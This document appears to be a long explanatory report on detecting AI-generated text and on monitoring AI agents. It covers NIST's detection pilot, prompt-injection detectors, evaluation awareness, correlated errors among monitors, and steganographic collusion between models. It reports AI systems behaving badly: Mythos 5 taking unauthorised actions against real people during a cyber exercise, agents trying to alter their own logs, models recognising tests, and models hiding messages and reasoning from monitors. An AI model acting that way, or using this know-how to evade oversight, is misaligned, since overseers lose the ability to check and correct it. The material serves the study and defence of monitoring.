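NIST tested both generators and detectors in a public pilot that began in April 2024 and took its last entries in January 2025. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) report the results in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*. For each topic, generator teams received about 25 news articles, and their software had to write summaries of up to 250 words that would pass as human writing. Detector teams received AI and human summaries without the articles and scored each one from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

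172 individuals and organisations registered, but only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part, making 48 and 348 valid submissions respectively. In the first detector round, all the AI summaries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which NIST ran itself. The next two rounds added the generator teams' summaries. The win rates in the table come from *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025).

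| Detector round | Detector teams | Submissions | AI summaries | Human summaries | Detector win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 | 52% |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 | 56% |
| 3 | 6 | 161 (one from NIST) | 1,503 | 180 | 76% |

Lee and Iyer count a win for the detector if its AUC against a generator is above 0.5 and its average squared error on the AI summaries is below 0.25, which is the error it would get by scoring every summary 0.5. The squared error doesn't include human summaries, so a detector that scored almost everything close to 1 could win even if it ranked the summaries barely better than chance.

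Detectors varied widely in the first round. The best had an AUC of 0.996 on GPT-3.5 and 1.000 on GPT-4, while several others fell below 0.4. The team behind the best detector also submitted one that scored every GPT-3.5 and human summary at or near zero. The low win rate mostly reflects weak detectors, because NIST hadn't tuned either model to fool detectors and the best detector separated their summaries from human ones almost perfectly.

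In the later rounds, some generators deceived most detectors, while some detectors caught the output of almost every generator. One company's single third-round submission, a detector, had an AUC above 0.995 against GPT-4 and just over half of the generator teams' submissions. Its squared error on the 180 human summaries was so small that it can have scored at most 4 of them above 0.5, so it would have worked well at an ordinary threshold.

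The most extreme result in the other direction was an AUC of 0.008, meaning the detector rated almost every summary in one generator submission as more human than the human ones. The summaries fooled this detector but were still far from matching human writing. Reversing the detector's scores would give an AUC of 0.992. By the inequality that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, that requires a total variation distance of at least 0.87 between the generated and human summaries. This estimate is rough because the submission contained only ten summaries.

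Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved, because more of them had AUCs close to 1 in each round. Some of the rise may have other causes. Five of the 11 teams dropped out, and if they had the weaker detectors, the average would have risen without anyone improving. One company made 92 of the 161 submissions in the third round. Teams received their results after each submission, so they could keep adjusting to the same test. The third test also reused all 530 summaries from the second, which supplied more than half of the third test's human-written summaries.

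The pilot is also a poor guide to current systems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and short news summaries give a detector less evidence than longer texts do. Lee and Iyer warn that the results don't automatically apply to real-world use, and they want more developers of leading models to take part. They also found that some detector submissions didn't seem to be genuine attempts, including one that gave every summary a score of 1.

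NIST planned a second round for 2026 and published the evaluation plan in February (NIST, 2026). Under the plan, teams called prompters write instructions that make the generators produce accurate or misleading text. Detectors must also predict what share of readers would believe each text. A generator counts as most successful when a detector's AUC is close to 0.5. It gets less credit for driving the AUC towards zero, which avoids rewarding results like the AUC of 0.008.

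The plan scheduled the first test phase for July. By June, NIST had updated its *GenAI* page to move the rehearsal to September and October and leave the test phase dates open. In late October, NIST still listed the rehearsal as coming soon and had posted no results.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Studies of adaptive attacks have generally found that defences with excellent scores on fixed test sets do far worse once attackers respond to them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 language-model defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those defences block harmful requests and planted instructions, so the 90% figure can't be applied to detectors of forged faces or images.

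The size of the drop also depends on which cases researchers choose. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. But it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that it had identified as vulnerable, which exaggerates the difference.

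Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption is. An operator may reasonably accept such a defence if each success would cost a forger more than it earned. But the operator has to estimate that cost, and the estimate can quickly go out of date when forgers can share a working method. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* recommends ongoing tests that measure the total harm adaptive attackers cause over time, which would reveal a change in cost sooner than a single test.

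### What to keep secret

NIST originally planned to keep every type of attack in its 2023 liveness test secret from developers. Ngan and colleagues explain that this should encourage developers to build detectors that work on unknown attacks rather than tune them to particular ones, and that real attackers don't advertise their methods either. NIST also allowed each developer only two algorithms, a much stricter limit than in the text pilot.

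Keeping attack types secret makes the test a better measure of performance on unfamiliar attacks but makes the results harder to use. NIST still identifies some types only by number, so a bank can read the miss rate for Type 4 attacks without learning what its staff should look for. The secrecy hinders attackers less, because they can try each publicly known type. Withholding instructions for making a particularly good artefact is easier to justify, and a liveness-testing standard reproduced by nlfnorm.cz lets public reports leave out such details.

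The case for openness is strongest for the detector's design. Nasr and colleagues follow the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. If a detector does well only because forgers don't understand it, a leak or a careful study of its decisions can ruin it. Outside researchers can also find weaknesses in a published design before criminals do, though criminals can read the same research. An operator whose detector is already in use may need time to repair a weakness before anyone publishes it.

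Testers can keep their data secret while publishing their methods and error rates. In most of the PAN contests, which include the Voight-Kampff task, entrants submit software that the organisers run on their own system. NIST's 2026 plan takes the same approach, with a limit on submissions and a test set that NIST may never release. These rules would have prevented a team from adjusting its detector 92 times to the same summaries. They also prevent outsiders from checking the labels or judging how well the test resembles real use, so the organisers have to do both themselves. Even a secret test set becomes less reliable as developers receive results on it, so the organisers have to keep adding new material.

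### Conditions that favour each side

The same detector can face very different contests depending on where an organisation uses it:

| Setting | Who usually acts last | Attempts | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank account online | Forger | Many, across different accounts | Low |
| Posting a picture on a social network | Forger at first, network if it rechecks | Almost unlimited | Low |
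| Applying for a passport | Office, if it rechecks its files | Few | High, if the office investigates |
| Crossing a border | Officer, if the gate refers the traveller | Few | High |

Forgers have the advantage in online account opening even against a fairly good detector. They can try cheaply, see the result at once and keep using what works, while the bank waits for evidence of fraud. Cutting the detector's miss rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds from 64% to 18%. Limiting the forger to three attempts would reduce it to 14% even with the original detector. A bank should do both if it can, but the limit works only if the forger can't start again under another name.

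In NIST's text pilot, detector teams acted last in every round, could submit repeatedly and faced no penalty for failing. Only three of the six generator teams returned for a second round. The rise in the win rate is therefore evidence of what detectors can do when they have time to study a forger's finished work. It is much weaker evidence of how a monitor would perform if it had to decide immediately and its opponent could respond the next day.

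## Language models checking the output of other models

In NIST's text pilot, detectors had to tell machine writing from human writing. That skill is useless in a company where AI agents write nearly all the code, messages and reports that the monitor reads. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's work and flags anything suspicious.

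monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, call such monitors the main oversight of the agents that AI companies run internally, and note that developers often build them from their own models. The volume of material can be enormous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' work, after some models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude, Anthropic's own model, for review. If Claude had wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 of them, staff would have had 920 false alarms to investigate.

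The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the search's miss rate is unknown because nobody has an independent count of incidents. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of records from models with internet access.

### What the monitor reads

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explain that a monitor may review an agent's actions, its stated reasoning or both. The monitored model writes much of this material itself:

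| Material | Who produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and reports | The monitored model | They describe work that the model didn't do |
| Code | The monitored model | It does something its comments don't mention |
| Stated reasoning | The monitored model | It omits or misstates the grounds for an action |
| Tool results | A website, database or program | They contain planted instructions, or the model misquotes them |
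| Action log | Recording software | The model gains access to the log and edits it |

Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, published in January 2026 by METR, an independent evaluator, suggests that this text may make cheating and similar problems easier to detect. But models can also do substantial reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. The absence of suspicious reasoning in the text is therefore now weaker evidence of good behaviour.

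A monitor of agents has to check separately whether a record is true and whether it came from its claimed source. A price that came from a shop's website may still be wrong, and an agent may invent a price that happens to be right.

A monitor often can't tell from a report's wording whether the report is true, or whether a true report is misleading. For example, an agent can write that all 212 of a program's tests passed whether it ran them or skipped them. If agents write this equally often in both cases, the total variation distance between true and false reports is 0, and a monitor that sees only the report can't do better than guess. A true report can still mislead if the tests passed because the agent changed them. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its surroundings.

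### Recognising who wrote a text

A monitor could try to check a record's source by its style. Language models can do this to some extent, but how well they do depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The weaker models often chose based on the order of the summaries. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the researchers swapped the order, averaged over this task and a similar one about quality.

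GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were all worse at recognizing their own summaries when shown one summary at a time instead of a pair. The single-summary test is closer to a monitor's situation. In that test, GPT-4 classified almost every summary as not its own, including those it had written. After further training on 500 examples, however, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy on pairs, so the text did contain usable evidence of who wrote it.

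Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models on single texts and found almost no ability to recognize their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Every model then judged whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts of each length. Since a model had written only a tenth of them, it could score 90% by always denying authorship. Average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

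On the longer texts, the models named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their guesses, although only 40% of the texts came from those two families. In their explanations, the models associated good writing with GPT and Claude, so they were apparently judging quality rather than authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from another team, whose models picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who wrote it.

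A model can also respond differently to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models were less uncertain about the next word after reading text they had generated themselves, even when every model was writing as a pirate. But low uncertainty doesn't reliably identify a model's own text. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), human summaries tended to be more predictable to one small model, Ministral-3-8B, than its own summaries were. That paper instead trains a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading.

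Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them to others. A monitor built from the same model as the agent might therefore rate the agent's work too highly. The experiment measured quality ratings, so it doesn't show how many false records such a monitor would miss.

### Finding planted instructions

An agent reading a web page may find instructions to ignore its user and do something else, such as reveal private data. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checking the page's source doesn't help, because the page did come from the website it appears to come from. The monitor has to distinguish instructions meant to hijack the agent from the ordinary ones on most pages, such as "click here to log in".

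In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 38,675 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contained an injection and the other was a clean copy, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers favoured. Most of the injections came from real websites. The table shows results on pages in HTML, the code of a web page. The miss rates follow from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, since injected and clean pages were about equally common.

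| Detector | Injected pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 1.4% |

The large general models either catch nearly all the injections but raise far too many false alarms, or raise few false alarms but miss many injections. If 1 page in 1,000 contained an injection, fewer than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's flags would be correct, compared with about 7% for BrowseSafe-Guard, a very small model that Chen and colleagues trained for this one job. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. When the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format, it made more errors, missing about 6% of injections and wrongly flagging about 7% of clean pages.

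The false-alarm rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages. Its false-alarm rate on HTML was 6.5% counting only the pages it judged, but 23.6% counting each refusal as a flag.

The real miss rates may be higher than those measured in the test. Chen and colleagues asked three language models twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. So an injection that most such models overlook would rarely have entered the collection.

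Some models flagged an injection when asked to look for one, then followed the same injection while carrying out a task, so detecting injections and resisting them need separate tests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) similarly points out that counting successful attacks doesn't measure a detector, because an attack may fail either because the detector caught it or because the agent ignored it.

Detectors can also fail on harmless material of an unfamiliar kind, much as liveness detectors do with new cameras. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on the output of agents' tools, such as database records. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of the tool results in one collection and 67% in another. Because a single task involves several tool results, ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69% of the tasks in the first collection. Another detector, from Horizon-Labs,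 flagged none of the results in that collection and 0.7% in the other. A low false-alarm rate on tool results is therefore possible, but an operator can't infer it from tests on ordinary text.

Many systems convert a PDF to plain text before a monitor checks it, which erases the difference between visible text and text hidden from human readers. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested a detector that used both the text and the file's structure. It scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart in all 973 matched pairs, but classified only 95.9% of those files correctly because it had to use one threshold for all of them. PromptGuard, an existing detector that received only the extracted text, missed many of the injections.

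### Recognising staged tests

Developers test how a model behaves by inventing situations, such as a company with fictional employees whose data the model could misuse. These scenarios are forged inputs meant to pass for real work, so the model under test is in the position of a monitor. If it can recognise the test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models distinguish tests from real use in 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which builds on that work, cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify an alignment test and its precise purpose from a transcript. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' ability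 to recognise tests increases with size according to a power law, though the study covers only a few model families.

In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure corresponds to a detection rate rather than overall accuracy, since it doesn't include the false-alarm rate, which here would be the share of real tasks on which the model has the same thought. The model may also have considered the possibility without concluding that it was true.

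The 96% rate in tests doesn't establish whether the model can distinguish tests from real tasks, because the rate in real tasks also matters. If the model also had the thought in 96% of real tasks, the thought would carry no information about whether a task was a test. If it had the thought in only 5% of real tasks, the total variation distance between tests and real tasks would be at least 0.91, and the model could distinguish them well. Even then, if only 1 task in 1,000 were a test, the thought would be correct about 2% of the time.

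The figure also depends on what the researchers count. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which the corresponding figure was 43%. Anthropic read the model's internal states and counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to affect a choice. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic used a stricter criterion and different scenarios. Neither figure measures the rate on real tasks.

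A model that mistakes real inputs for fake ones can do serious harm. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid grounds for this.

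In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the misleading information came from outside the model. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The instructions were false, although nobody had forged them, and nothing in them indicated the mistake.

### When monitors share blind spots

An operator who doesn't trust a single monitor can run several and investigate whatever any of them flags. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of false records. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same record 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each monitor's misses fall on the same records, the three together miss at least 5%, which is 50 times as many. Adding more monitors that miss those same records would never bring the figure below 5%, but it would add false alarms.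 Shared misses also limited the combined liveness detectors in NIST's test.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, called CAPA. It compares how often the models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

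A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each possible answer, but for yes-or-no decisions it reduces to counting how often both are right or both are wrong. If two of the monitors in the example were independent, both would be right on 81% of false records and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they share half their misses, both are right on 85% and both wrong on 5%, so agreement is 90% and CAPA is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. This rise in agreement from 82% to 90% means the pair misses five times as many false records together.

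Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The effect was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as most monitors are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar errors even when their companies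 and designs differed.

Tests of more recent models show that voting may not help when errors coincide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote account for some of that gap.

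A monitor can share blind spots with the agent as well as with other monitors. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers and found that it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues tested nine judge models on free-text answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

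These results concern exam questions, and the monitors' errors may overlap more or less on deliberately false records. To measure the overlap, an operator would have to give all the monitors the same false records and count how many all of them accept. Until then, using a monitor from a different developer is sensible, but it does not justify multiplying the monitors' miss rates to estimate how often they would all miss a false record.

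### Monitors weaker than the models they check

The newest model is often the one that most needs checking, so its monitor may be less capable. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this gap through games between two models. A player called Houdini tries to thwart oversight, and a usually weaker player called Guard tries to prevent it. The researchers first measure how often each model wins in each role. They then give it a separate score for each role on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rank players. For a Guard with score G and a Houdini with score H,

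chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 24% if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

Those scores measure skill at one game, which may grow faster or slower than general ability. In the researchers' model, skill is flat at first, rises linearly with general ability over some range, and then levels off. Suppose the Guard and Houdini start with equal skill, then the Guard gains 400 points of general ability and Houdini gains 800. If each point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles, the Guard ends up 400 skill points behind and wins 9% of games. If Houdini instead gains only half a point of skill per point of general ability, while the Guard still gains a full point, their skill remains equal and the Guard wins half. A weaker monitor can therefore keep up on tasks where extra ability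 helps checking more than deception.

The model is useful for showing that the type of task can matter as much as the size of the gap. Its win rates are less useful for choosing a monitor, since an operator needs to know the monitor's miss rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate. In real tasks, unlike in the games, the operator can sometimes give the monitor evidence that the stronger model could not have altered.

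### Trusted references for agents

Software detected morphed passport photographs more consistently when it could compare them with a picture the applicant hadn't supplied. Monitors of agents can make similar and often more precise comparisons. The other biometric evidence applies less directly to them, because a silicone mask reflects light differently from skin no matter who makes it, while a false sentence may look just like a true one.

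If an agent reports that its tests passed, the monitor can run the same tests on a separate machine, using a copy that the agent couldn't change. Some correct programs occasionally fail, for instance because a network is slow. If that happens 2% of the time, a single repeat would wrongly flag 2% of true reports. Flagging only after three independent failures would wrongly flag 8 in a million, and would still catch a program that always fails. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the report was or how capable the agent is, but it doesn't show that the tests cover everything that matters.

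A tool can sign its results with a private key that the agent doesn't have, so the monitor can tell whether the agent quoted a database correctly. The signature has to cover the request and the time, or the agent could present an old answer as a new one. The monitor also needs a separate list of requests, because it can't tell from a signature on one result whether the agent left out another.

Logs can show what the agent did if the agent can't edit them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that operators should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input and protect the software that records it because that software is critical to security. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found agents running GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter their own logs, though METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in altering its recorded reasoning. A log kept by a separate computer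 that only receives entries is a much better reference than a file in the agent's workspace.

| Claim | Possible reference | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests passed" | Running the original tests again | Whether the tests are adequate |
| "The database returned this figure" | A signed result | Whether the figure is correct |
| "I didn't open that file" | An independent log | Activity that the log doesn't cover |
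| "I deleted it to save space" | None | The reason for the action |

A passport official who doubts a photograph can take another, because the applicant is present. An agent's intention, in the last row, cannot be checked this way. The monitor can establish that the agent deleted a file and that the disk was nearly full, but an agent hiding evidence might have deleted the file under the same conditions.

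Questioning a model can still expose inconsistencies in its explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This casts doubt on its claim that it believed the targets were simulated, but doesn't establish what led to the attacks. The researchers also found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

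Testing a monitor requires examples for which the correct answer is known. NIST knows which of its test photographs are morphs because someone made them for the purpose. A researcher can likewise insert a false test result and count how many monitors miss it. To measure how well monitors recognise bad intentions, researchers would need examples from models whose intentions are known. They can produce some by instructing a model to deceive, but a model that deceives without instructions may behave differently.

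### Long records and internal states

A monitor of agents often has far more material to check than a passport office. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and to go unnoticed, a false statement about one step has to fit the files, the timing and the later results. But the guarantee that Chakraborty and colleagues proved for many samples helps little here, because the steps of a task depend on each other and one false record among a thousand true ones may leave the rest unchanged.

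Long records also give the monitor more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest tool results and its errors are independent, a task with 200 honest results has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator can set a stricter threshold for flagging each step or have the monitor judge the record as a whole.

A developer can also examine the model's activations, which are closer to a measurement than to testimony because the model doesn't write them as a message to the monitor. A common method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell test prompts from real-use prompts in six models. In each model, the AUC was above 0.7 at the layer where the probe worked best.

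That shows the information is present, but an AUC of 0.7 is far too low for a monitor. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, such a probe would catch about 6% of test prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Better probes may exist, and a probe could provide evidence that the model's text omits. But training one requires labelled examples, which are hardest to obtain for intentions. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a customer who can only send requests to another company's model doesn't have.

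## Hidden messages and collusion between models

An agent's report can be useful, well written and accurate in every detail, and still carry a hidden message for another agent. Unlike a forged image of a face, which is false even when no detector can tell, the report may contain nothing false. Rerunning the agent's tests or checking a database's signature doesn't reveal the message, because the tests really did pass and the signature is valid.

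Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. Watermarking uses similar statistical methods, but a watermark is meant to be found. Steganography threatens any system in which a monitor reads the messages agents send each other, because the agents could coordinate through messages that the monitor reads and approves. Two or more AI systems collude when they coordinate against the interests of the people who oversee them, and hidden messages are only one way to do this.

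### The prisoners and the warden

Simmons first formulated the standard version of the problem in 1983 (*The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, 1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one and stops anything that looks like a code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that seem innocent.

Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* later summarised the earlier paper's result. If each letter carries a 20-bit check that lets the other prisoner confirm who wrote it, a letter forged by the warden would pass about once in a million tries. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for a hidden message and keep 12 for the check, a forged letter would pass once in 4,096 tries, and the visible text would be unaffected. Under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking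 the cipher behind the check.

A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active one also changes them. American postal censors in the Second World War acted as active wardens when they deleted the X's from love letters, moved the hands of watches sent by post and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggests that the change destroyed a signal whose meaning the censor didn't know.

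### How much a passive monitor can miss

Christian Cachin proved in 1998 that a passive monitor's success depends on how far message-bearing text differs from ordinary text. Cachin measured the difference by relative entropy instead of total variation distance. For ordinary text with distribution p and message-bearing text with distribution q, it is

D = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)),

with the sum running over every possible text x. If D is at most ε bits, any detector with false-alarm rate f and miss rate m must satisfy

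f log₂(f/(1 − m)) + (1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/m) ≤ ε.

If a detector never raises a false alarm, f is 0 and the inequality reduces to log₂(1/m) ≤ ε, so the miss rate m is at least 2^(−ε). If ε is 0.01, the detector misses at least 99.3% of messages. Allowing 1% false alarms barely helps, because the detector can then catch at most about 2.7% of messages, while flagging at random would catch 1%.

As with posts from one social media account, more messages from one sender give a monitor more evidence, because relative entropy adds up over independent messages. At 0.01 bits each, 100 messages give 1 bit, which lowers the minimum miss rate for the whole collection to 50%, and 1,000 messages lower it to about 0.1%. The bound no longer rules out such low miss rates, but it doesn't guarantee that any detector will achieve them.

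If the relative entropy is exactly 0, more messages don't help either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed in 2022 that this perfect concealment is possible in principle. The result assumes that everyone knows the distribution of ordinary text. Nobody knows that distribution for human letters, but a language model computes a probability for every word it might write next. The sender and receiver must also share a secret key. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) describes them exchanging it over a secure channel beforehand. Two agents that have never had a private channel would have to get the key another way.

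Perfect concealment also has practical limits. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method from 2022 sometimes garbles the message and needs too much computation to work easily with a language model's full vocabulary. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that encodings that rely on keeping overall frequencies unchanged stay hidden only while those frequencies hold, and that the sender generally doesn't know which distribution the monitor will measure against. An evaluator who varies the test inputs may change the frequencies.

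### What models can do when told to hide something

The theorem sets a limit for monitors, but only a sufficiently capable model can exploit it. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) reports some of the first tests of this ability. One model had to pass a message to another while an overseer model read the conversation. GPT-4 succeeded about 26% of the time, more often than the five older or smaller models tested. An attempt counted as a success only if the receiver got the message and the overseer didn't, so the figure doesn't show how often the overseer noticed.

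GPT-4 had difficulty agreeing on a method for hiding messages without discussing it first. Two copies of the model independently chose the same simple method about 56% of the time and the same complex one about 16%. GPT-4 could do the calculations needed for perfect concealment only for tiny examples. In the tests, stronger models improved more as senders of hidden messages than as overseers. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that time, but they expected the ability to grow.

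Newer models hide messages much more easily. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish this from the harder skill of working through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else. A model with that skill would defeat any monitor that relies on reading its chain of thought. Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that frontier models could hide messages. By Schulz and colleagues' account, the best result on hidden reasoning in that study was tracking a two-valued variable through a few updates, and their replication suggests that even this small gain probably came from the model working out the answer internally rather than in the hidden text.

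In one set of tests, Schulz and colleagues gave eight frontier models a method for hiding values in text, along with two worked examples. The models had to answer an ordinary user's question while hiding ten values in the answer. The prompt supplied these values in the messaging tests, while in the reasoning tests the model computed each value from the previous one. GPT-5-mini, acting as the monitor, rated how suspicious each answer was from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or lower as covert.

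Several combinations of model and method produced messages that were both accurate and covert, but essentially none did the same for reasoning. The models recorded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance, apparently because they could compute only a few steps silently and weren't using the hidden record to compute the rest. Anthropic's safety refusals kept Claude out of most of these tests. Schulz and colleagues checked that the monitor gave low scores to innocent text and high scores to conspicuous insertions.

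The researchers also trained Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, by rewarding it for accurate values and penalising it when the monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Behaviour | Visible task | Training steps | Accuracy of the recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in an unreadable but undisguised format | None | Very few | Nearly 100% |
| Hidden message | Short reasoning questions | About 100 | Nearly 100% |
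| Hidden reasoning | Short reasoning questions | 760 | 69% |
| Hidden reasoning | Packing puzzle | About 20 | 100% |

The packing puzzle was easier to hide reasoning in because its answers are repetitive and leave many arbitrary choices. Without any training, GPT-5.5 could reason covertly in this puzzle and got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. None of the other eight models succeeded. A model's ability to hide reasoning therefore depends heavily on the visible task, and operators of monitors have most reason to worry about long outputs in which many different answers would be equally acceptable.

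### What models do without being told

All of those models had instructions to hide something, and either a method for doing it or instructions to design one. The results show that models can hide things when instructed, but not whether they would do so in ordinary work. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a model in public use.

Motwani and colleagues argue that hidden collusion could arise without any wish to deceive. Suppose training gives two agents 8 points for honest work and 10 for colluding, but deducts 5 if the monitor catches them. Open collusion then earns 5, honest work 8 and hidden collusion 10. Training that only counts points will favour hidden collusion if the agents happen to discover it. Mathew and colleagues found in 2024 that hidden messaging can emerge when researchers train models against a monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent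 Systems* (2026) therefore warns developers not to train agents against the signal that detects open collusion, since this encourages less visible kinds.

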